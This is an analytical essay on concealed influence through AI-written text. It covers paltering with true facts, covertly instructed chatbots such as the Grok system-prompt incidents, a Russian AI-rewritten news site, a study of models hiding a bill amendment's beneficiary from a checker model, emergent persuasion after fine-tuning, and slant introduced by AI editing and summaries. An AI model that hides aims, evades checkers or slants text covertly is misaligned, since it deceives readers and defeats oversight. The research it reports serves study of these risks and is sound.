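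People seem to be harder to persuade when they distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when participants thought it politically biased. An operator with a political aim may therefore have a reason to hide that aim even when its model argues only with facts.

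### Slanting with true facts

These experiments mostly measured open persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the expert comparison, each participant's partner argued openly for one side. The results therefore cannot show that concealed influence is weak. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that brief covert mentions in everyday chats persuade much less than long conversations full of information.

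A persuader who relies on facts can also conceal how it chose them. The council could write:

> The charge would cut traffic in the centre by a tenth. All the money would go to electric buses. A driver who comes in once a month would pay £72 a year.

Each sentence in the notice is plain and fits the council's plan. But most of the people who pay will drive in far more often than once a month, and the notice leaves out the £1,400 a year that daily drivers will pay. If we scored the notice by counting its fact-checkable claims, it would get full marks for information and we would miss the slant. Selective emphasis works through facts, so facts and wording are not really competing explanations of what changes minds.

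Costello and colleagues found signs of this in another experiment, in which they told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it was asked to argue for conspiracy theories, 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction. Belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Part of this difference came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the opposite. In conversations where it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

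The researchers think the model was *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. The researchers did not test these methods separately, and a few false claims remained, so we don't know how much the selection of facts contributed. Few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, so it is hard to argue for one truthfully. A traffic charge has true facts on both sides, and a model could probably make a one-sided case for it without saying anything close to false.

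The best reply is that readers can at least inspect and contest a stated fact. A resident can ask where the figure of a tenth comes from, and an opponent of the charge can publish a different estimate. The word "relief" contains no figure to check. Corrections can also work well. After GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level.

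That advantage is real, but it depends on having time and knowing what to check. A participant in the expert comparison faced 37 claims in about 14 minutes and would have had to check more than two a minute. Someone checking the council's list for false statements would find none. The resident needs someone to tell her about the £1,400. A local newspaper could do that if the council sent the same notice to every household, but a reporter would not normally see what a chatbot told her in private.

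## The view that the danger is a secretly instructed model

A chatbot's private conversation with one resident matters more if a single company can decide what the chatbot tells everybody. People who hold this view care more about who writes a model's instructions than about whether it persuades through wording or facts.

Suppose 200 councils use writing software from the firm that also sells road cameras, and the firm has secretly told the model to describe traffic charges warmly. The case for worrying about this has four steps:

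1. A few companies run the models that most people use, so a small number of people can set the instructions.
2. One instruction applies to every conversation. To get the same result by hand, the firm would have to win over press officers in 200 councils, and any of them might refuse or talk to a reporter.
3. The text sounds neutral, and neither the officers nor the residents can see the instruction, so nobody has an obvious reason to object.
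4. The text changes enough minds to matter.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, which describe how companies deploy chatbots, but the other two need evidence. The argument also covers much more than warm words about traffic. *Unknown Unknowns* describes ten categories of hidden intentions a model might have.

### Amendments that hide their beneficiary

Lobbyists were hiding favours in innocuous wording long before language models could help them. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, campaign contributions raised a group's predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted from 7% to 26%. Contributions were more closely linked to results at the amendment stage, which few people watch, than in public debates and votes. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) predicted that AI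 would help lobbyists find the smallest change to a bill that would do the most for a narrow interest. Such a system would also have to judge whether a human reader would notice that the change mattered.

Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, tested whether models could write amendments that benefit a company without revealing it as the beneficiary. They matched real US congressional bills with companies the bills might affect, producing 4,439 bill-company pairs. One model played the company's lobbyist and drafted the amendments. A second model, the checker, then tried to pick out the beneficiary from a shortlist of companies.

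In one case the bill renewed child nutrition programmes, and the hidden client was a food retailer with a strong network of local suppliers. The model proposed that schools buy more local produce, citing small farmers and healthier meals. Many people with no stake in the retailer would support this proposal.

The largest model in the main test was Alibaba's Qwen 72B. When it played both roles, the checker named the right company for 83.7% of the first drafts. After two rounds of redrafting, that figure fell by 42.4 percentage points, to about 41%. By an automated score, 83.5% of the final amendments would still deliver the planned benefit, down from 96.1% of the first drafts.

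Ten human evaluators reviewed 100 of these simulations. They thought 90.4% of the first-draft amendments would bring the planned benefit, close to the automated score of 91.0% for the same kind of sample. They also judged 82.6% of the benefits large enough to raise the company's profits or give it a substantial advantage. But the evaluators did not try to identify the hidden company, so the experiment shows that a model can deceive another model, but not whether it could deceive a legislator.

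The fall makes the checker look worse than it was. The 4,439 pairs came from 936 bills, so random guessing would have found the right company about 21% of the time, and the checker still did about twice as well. But it was also told that somebody was hiding a benefit and given a shortlist describing each company's business, which a committee clerk would not have.

Some of the fall may also be because the amendments favoured the company less strongly. The score measured whether an amendment would help the company, not whether it would help the company more than its rivals. A clause about local produce helps every retailer with local suppliers, so a checker may be unable to tell which one the clause was meant to benefit even if its judgement is sound. Some of the planned benefits were also far-fetched. For a bill about the boundaries of a Native American reservation, the model had to help a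 property investment trust, and it reasoned that better infrastructure there would let the trust trade mortgage securities faster.

In a smaller test with a mid-sized model, the checker found the beneficiary 78% of the time when the drafting model had no specific instruction to conceal it, and 62% when it had one. The instruction therefore reduced detection even before any redrafting. All these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at both hiding and detecting such favours.

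### An instruction that failed to stay hidden

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and got a reply that also brought up the subject.

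xAI explained that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This time it promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

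The episode supports the first two steps of the argument. One person, or a few, changed some text early one morning, and the change affected answers across the platform. The episode doesn't support the third step, because Grok raised the subject unprompted and users noticed at once. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each user would have seen a relevant but slanted answer, and the change might have lasted much longer. The instructions that make the news are the clumsy ones, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how many careful ones exist.

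A more gradual change to Grok was closer to the main danger this view describes. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive system prompts, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the extract in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

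One of Grok's answers changed after Musk complained about it, WUSF (2025) reported. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok first answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix that by the morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns.

The instruction was only partly concealed, because Musk had announced what he wanted and anyone could look up the published prompts. Still, a person who asked Grok a question saw the answer but not the instruction.

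The leftward third also suggests that an operator cannot control a model's output very precisely. In July 2025, after another change to its instructions, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the directive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). An instruction with side effects like these is hard to keep secret, although later models may follow subtle instructions more reliably.

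### A news site with a set slant

An operator can also use a model to write for readers who never see a chatbot. DCWeekly looked like a Washington news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. It took most of its other articles from real news outlets, probably to make the site look genuine.

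Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from partisan outlets almost word for word. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The site mistakenly published some of them with the model's notes still in the text. In one note, the model wrote that the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". In others, it mentioned a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government.

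Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the same operation before and after its switch to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. The range of subjects also widened, and a measure of the variety of topics within articles rose by about half. The site no longer needed sources that already shared its slant, because the model could add the slant to mainstream news.

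To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 US adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Participants rated how far they agreed with each article's main claim. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles raised agreement slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

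The operation published far more without any detectable loss of persuasiveness per article. The AI may not account for all of the extra volume, since the operators could have changed other things in the same month. The survey also had no neutral rewrite of the same news, so it cannot separate the effect of the slant from the effect of the facts and claims in the articles. It measured agreement straight after reading, among people the researchers had paid to read.

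Outside a survey, DCWeekly had to find its own readers, whereas people come to a popular chatbot with questions. Producing more content helps an influence campaign only if people see it. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which reviews several influence campaigns, some of them state-linked, found that AI had increased their speed and scale while the content remained low in quality and sophistication.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

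In all these cases, somebody wanted the text to be slanted. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, asked whether a model would try to persuade people without being told to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 600 claims that ranged from established facts to incitements to violence. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user to accept it.

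The researchers first tried *steering*, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs to bring out a trait such as malice or flattery. Steering did not reliably make the model more persuasive, even when they steered it towards persuasion. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless positions, after removing every argument that used false claims.

| Kind of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after fine-tuning |
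|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

Training the model to argue for harmless positions made it much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. Fine-tuning it instead on malicious answers raised attempts to promote plainly harmful acts from 0% to 82% and reduced attempts to convince doubters of established facts from 91% to 6%.

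If larger models behave similarly, searching for secret instructions would miss part of the problem. For example, a firm might train a model to sell road cameras and find that it also promotes claims nobody chose.

But the attempts in this experiment were mostly open. In the published examples, the fine-tuned model's replies include an explicit statement of disagreement with the user, followed by arguments for the opposing view. The experiment also counted attempts to persuade without measuring whether anyone changed their mind, and it covered one small model and one set of persuasive arguments.

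The judging model may also have overcounted attempts to persuade. Chang and colleagues describe the original model as usually balanced, yet the judging model labelled 78% of the original model's replies on controversial issues as containing an attempt to persuade. Some of those replies may have merely explained the other side to a sceptical user. The researchers did not check the labels against human judgements.

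### Would exposure deter an operator?

A company that secretly instructs its model takes a commercial risk, because an employee can leak the instruction and customers who feel cheated can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes. In May 2025, xAI reversed the change to its chatbot's instructions within a day or so, disowned it, and promised to publish its prompts, which suggests that it feared exposure would harm its reputation.

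The risk is smaller for operators without a reputation to lose. After the BBC exposed DCWeekly, the people behind it quickly set up several similar sites posing as news outlets from other American cities. Even for a known brand, the deterrent depends on users noticing the influence and objecting to it. Researchers have begun to test how users react to a covertly persuasive chatbot.

Defenders of the view can also reply that only operators who slant their model's output heavily risk exposure. Suppose the camera firm's model, when councils ask for a balanced summary, favours the charge in 52% of its summaries instead of 50%. No single summary would look odd, and an officer who read 50 of them would find, on average, only one more in favour than if the model were unbiased. A tester would need about 5,000 summaries to have a good chance of detecting the lean.

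A researcher with automatic access to the model could collect 5,000 summaries without much trouble, so the lean itself might well be discovered. It would be harder to prove that anyone had asked for it. In October 2026 a team led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the interface for software developers and insisted on a single name. The consumer apps refused to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see.

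An instruction, the choice of sources and the model's training could each produce the same answers, so even leans as large as these are not enough to identify the cause. Researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some of the Grok requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). But when Grok had no web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its recommendations depended heavily on the sources it found.

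A slight slant probably changes fewer minds than a strong one. But if the camera firm's summaries changed the mind of one reader in a hundred, the firm would still gain 1,000 supporters in a city where 100,000 people read them, enough to decide a close vote. It is uncertain whether wording that mild would change even that many minds, since brief covert mentions in everyday chats have only a small effect. If a tester finds the slant, the firm can say that it came from the training data.

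## The view that AI text slants without anyone intending it

A fourth view is that AI text can favour one side even when nobody asked for it, because ordinary editing and summarising shift meaning in consistent directions. If so, the camera firm might be telling the truth. A resident who asks a model only to tidy her letter about the traffic charge might send the council a different opinion from the one she wrote. If millions of people use a few similar models, the same small shift will recur in much of what they write and read.

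### Edits that change the meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar. To compare meanings, they turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a little and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction.

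One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to fix the grammar, a Claude model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages".

Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so some of the movement may come only from more formal prose. The experts had also commented on claims and evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. But even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives, which often express a judgement.

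Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured the opinions themselves. They asked nine models from five families to turn one-sentence arguments into social media posts and to improve posts that people had written on Twitter. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and a system prompt told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered its users a similar feature for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

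The researchers scored each text with five programs, which compared it with typical human texts for and against the topic. The combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and it put 87% of the human posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the score after it minus the score before. In one example, a post tagged "#feminist" joked that wanting a better world for everyone must make its writer ugly. A Llama model edited the post to describe the writer as "unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of 0.261.

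When polishing posts, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, shifted the average stance on all six Twitter topics, against atheism and in favour of the other five. The other models showed much the same pattern, with a few exceptions where the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. If polishing had only made every post more emphatic, posts on both sides would have moved towards the extremes, and the changes would have largely cancelled in a balanced sample.

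Those averages leave out edits that changed a post's side altogether, because few users would publish them. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted these separately:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
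| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control (drafting) | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty (drafting) | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model and the only one of the nine without public weights, reversed the stance of posts much less often. It still turned nearly one in five posts opposing feminism into posts that scored in favour of it.

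Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal these biases. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the bias of their edits (0.41 out of a maximum of 1). For example, the models tended to express favourable views of atheism, but their edits tended to be biased against it.

The scores are only a rough guide to opinion, however. One post scored as opposed to atheism was by someone who kept being asked about becoming a vicar and was scared it might happen. When a Gemma model added a request for prayers, the score moved further against atheism, although neither version expresses a view on it. Other changes are real reversals. A Ministral model rewrote a sarcastic post about cracking ice, tagged as a climate change hoax, as a warning tagged "#ClimateAction". The model may have missed the sarcasm, but readers would take the new post as sincere.

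### How assisted writers come across

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used human readers instead of a score. In their main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions with a rating, a few bullet points and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

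A separate group of 10,017 readers, who had not been told about the AI, rated the paragraphs and guessed what the writers were like. On 100-point scales, AI help made paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. It made writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, but 3.7 points less angry. The average change was about half as large when the model rewrote or improved the writer's full paragraph as when it worked from only a rating.

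This shift differs from the one in the Twitter posts because making people on both sides sound more extreme does not favour either side. Abdulhai and colleagues found another pattern when 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model were 69% more likely to end up with a neutral essay than those who wrote without one. The results may differ because Röttger's writers had to supply an opinion, while the essay writers could ask for a draft without giving one. The direction of the slant therefore depends on the topic, the task and how much the user has already written.

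Most of Röttger's writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet warning a new group of writers about this did not make them edit more or choose the AI paragraph less often. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could have been chance. A more elaborate method, which generated several drafts and picked the one predicted to match the writer's position best, reduced it to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because it also made them seem less clear and confident. A developer that removes the slant may therefore make its product less popular.

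To see whether the changes mattered, Röttger and colleagues had 7,996 other readers rate their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed impressions of the writer most, and was not detectable where it had changed them least. In another experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author and gave AI-assisted writers 1.6p more on average.

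The researchers conclude that the AI's effects come from the distortion rather than from AI help itself. But they sorted existing paragraphs by distortion instead of varying distortion while keeping everything else the same. AI changed impressions most when a person's own writing was weak, so in the high-distortion group its paragraphs were probably compared with unusually poor ones. The AI also wrote from bullet points and could add its own arguments. Readers found the AI's paragraphs more persuasive, but the experiment can't show how much of that came from their wording.

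### Summaries and the choices they affect

Many people now read a model's summary instead of the original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then used another model to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26% of cases.

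According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

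The gap is weak evidence about a typical summary, because the researchers chose reviews whose framing had changed drastically. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make a product less attractive. Only about 2% to 4% of the review summaries, depending on the model, switched between positive and negative.

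The method is also limited to one label per text. A peer reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, so a fair summary of a mixed review could count as a change. In their reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that two newer models, from Google and Alibaba, changed the label of more than 40% of the news interviews.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested how ordinary AI summaries affect political opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read accounts of Seattle's 1919 general strike and of student protests in 1968, then answer questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who read Wikipedia's accounts averaged 3.47, while those who read GPT-4o's default accounts averaged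 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to use a liberal framing, the average was 3.67.

The default accounts had about half the effect of deliberately liberal ones, though they contained no false statements and nobody meant them to persuade. But the finding is fragile, because the researchers found no reliable effect of the default accounts among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and they tested only two events, both protests. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so the experiment measures the difference between two sources, not how far either is from neutral.

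An AI summary can help people deceive readers even when the company that produces it has no such aim. In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The software looks for themes that recur across reviews, and fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do, so they produce more of those themes. Zhai and Ching report that after Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of sellers who manipulated reviews improved significantly more than their competitors' did.

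### How a small bias could spread

The effects on individual readers are mostly small, so the view also needs a reason to think that they add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a model of people who read one another's posts through an AI editor. It extends a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, every person updates their opinion:

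xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is the opinion that person i started with, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and λᵢ is how stubbornly they hold to it. The rest of the weight goes to what other people seem to think. Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i, and yⱼ(t) is the opinion that person j's post expresses after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version, every edit pulls the opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

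y = m x + (1 − m) ν

The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit.

Suppose everyone in the city starts at 0.40 on the traffic charge, slightly against it. Their writing assistant has ν = 0.80 and m = 0.95, so a person at 0.40 publishes a post at 0.42. With λ = 0.3, the average used in the main simulations, readers give 30% of the weight to their own starting opinion and 70% to the posts they see. After one round everyone is at (0.3 × 0.40) + (0.7 × 0.42) = 0.414. They then write slightly more favorable posts, which the assistant again makes more favorable, and after the second round they are at 0.423. Opinion eventually settles at 0.442, a shift of 0.042, which is about twice the 0.02 the assistant added to each person's first post.

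If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the total shift is:

long-run shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × average bias of the first edits

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.335, or about 2.1. It depends heavily on how stubborn residents are. If they gave 60% of the weight to their starting opinion, the multiplier would fall to about 0.65, and the network would dampen the bias instead of amplifying it.

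The researchers also ran simulations on the real follower network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on Gemma 3 12B's. When 60% of users had the AI edit every post about abortion, average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias. In the most susceptible population, it moved by 8.9 times the bias of the first edits.

That figure is a ratio, so the shift can still be small if the original bias is tiny. Gemma 3 12B also changed sides far more often than GPT-5.6 Luna, which suggests that a different assistant would have had less effect. The simulated users also take every edited post at face value, and no outside events intervene. Experiments with real groups support the Friedkin–Johnsen model in general, but nobody has measured λ for people who read AI-edited posts about abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that connecting the model to actual effects would require a large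 study on a real platform. The simulations give good reason to expect a persistent bias to push opinion in its direction, but they do not establish how far a real population would move.

Some evidence comes from real peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference. Detection software had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, and Abdulhai and colleagues examined papers that had one such review and one by a human. The AI-generated reviews had scores a full point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. Reviewers who break the rules by using AI may be more lenient anyway, so the model might not account for the whole difference.

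### The instruction behind X's explanations

A platform can also create a slant with an instruction that does not mention the topic. X's "Explain this post" button has Grok give background on a post, and xAI publishes the prompt for this feature. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran that prompt five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each run produced three short explanatory claims, 1,170 in all, and GPT-5.4 classified each claim by which side it supported.

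For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. One asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly candid). Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. Because the posts were the same in both tests, it is unlikely that the pro-life posts were simply easier to support. But the posts dated from 2016 and covered a single issue, so the instruction might have a different effect on other subjects.

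The guideline's wording does not show whether its writer never thought about abortion or expected the guideline to favour conservative positions generally. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) conclude that a platform's choices can greatly affect the direction and size of such biases. They think European law does not directly address these biases.

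A workshop abstract for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* goes further and calls the biases "easily controllable in practice". That seems true of adding a slant, but a slant that comes from the model itself is harder to remove. Instructing the models to keep the user's meaning did not stop them from changing it, and Röttger's longer instruction made little difference.

### Does a slant need an aim to count?

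An unintended slant involves no hidden aim, so it is not concealed influence under the working definition. Susser and colleagues would also exclude it, because they define manipulation as intentional. Investigators might detect such a slant by comparing thousands of texts before and after editing, but searching for leaked instructions or incriminating emails will not help, because nobody intended the slant.

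Klenk's idea of indifference fits some of these cases better. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arise because developers train models to produce text that human raters prefer, and raters may like writing that seems confident and well informed. A developer that does this aims to please users but may not care how the text affects anyone's opinion of gun control.

Suppose the camera firm tests its software and finds that it makes letters about traffic charges warmer. The firm did not plan this but decides to leave the software as it is. Knowing about the effect does not mean the firm wants it, though one could argue that the firm now has an aim because it knows about the effect, profits from it and could act. The firm might leave the slant alone because correcting it would make the letters less clear and lose customers.

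If the firm would quickly correct software that made the charges sound worse, but has left a favourable slant in place for a year, it is keeping that slant for its effect. If it also says nothing about it, the influence has become concealed. Outsiders cannot observe how a firm would treat the opposite slant, but they can sometimes see which slants it corrects and which it leaves. Musk's promise to fix an answer he disliked is evidence of this kind.

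A firm that ignores slants regardless of their direction is careless, but it isn't practicing concealed influence. It can still deceive its customers, for instance by advertising that its edits preserve the meaning of their text when its own tests show otherwise.

Users can also come to intend the slant. If a council officer learns that one assistant reliably makes the charge sound better, and picks it for that reason without telling residents, she is influencing them through word choice just as if she had written "relief" herself.

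## Does wording alone change judgement when the facts stay the same?

An officer who picks a writing assistant because it makes the traffic charge sound better expects the wording to influence residents. Psychologists have tested whether wording has this kind of effect for half a century by giving two groups the same facts in different words and comparing their judgements. The effects range from very large to undetectable, and researchers still disagree about whether the facts stayed the same in some of the famous cases.

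### Lives saved and cars smashed

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

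| Wording | Students | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| People "saved" | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| People who "die" | 155 | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people avoid risks when thinking about gains and take them when thinking about losses.

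The effect is real, though smaller than it first looked. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference of about 0.6 SD, roughly half the original. But the effect seems to depend on the gamble. Health campaigns can promise benefits ("have the test and you can catch cancer early") or warn of losses ("skip the test and you may miss it"). In 2006 Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen combined 165 comparisons of these two approaches, with about 50,000 participants, and found no reliable advantage for either. A traffic notice is more like a health campaign than a choice between a certainty and a gamble.

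David Mandel questioned whether the two groups in the disease problem had understood the same facts. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and in 2014 he found that most people took it to mean *at least* 200. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Valerie Reyna and her colleagues later reported that the effect remained after such clarifications, so the ambiguity may explain only part of the effect.

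Readers can also learn something from a choice of words. In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started out full, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the level has fallen. In the same way, a resident who reads "relief" might infer that someone who knows the city's traffic well considers it an affliction. Treating the word as testimony is sensible if the council chose it honestly, but a mistake if the camera firm chose it.

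A single verb can change people's judgement when they are unsure. In a 1974 study, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students short films of car crashes and asked some of them, "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Other students got the same question with a different verb. The average estimate was 40.5 miles an hour for "smashed into", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

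In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked them whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the students whose question about speed had used the word "smashed", 32% said yes, compared with 14% of those whose question had used "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed.

But the students were very poor at judging speed. Their average estimate for a crash filmed at 20 miles an hour was about the same as for crashes filmed at 40, so the verb may have been the best clue they had. Someone who sits in the city's traffic every morning has better evidence about it than the noun the council chose.

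### Crime as a beast or a virus

In a study closer to political opinion than those on speeds and gambles, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor could change what people wanted done about crime. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real wild beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone wanted to capture the beast, then kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source and stop the spread. If a metaphor leads people to apply the same kind of solution to crime, those who read about a crime "beast" should favour police and prisons, and those who read about a crime "virus" should favour tackling causes such as poverty.

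In the main experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighbourhoods, and the others read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Among those who gave a usable answer, 74% of the "beast" readers emphasised enforcement, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers.

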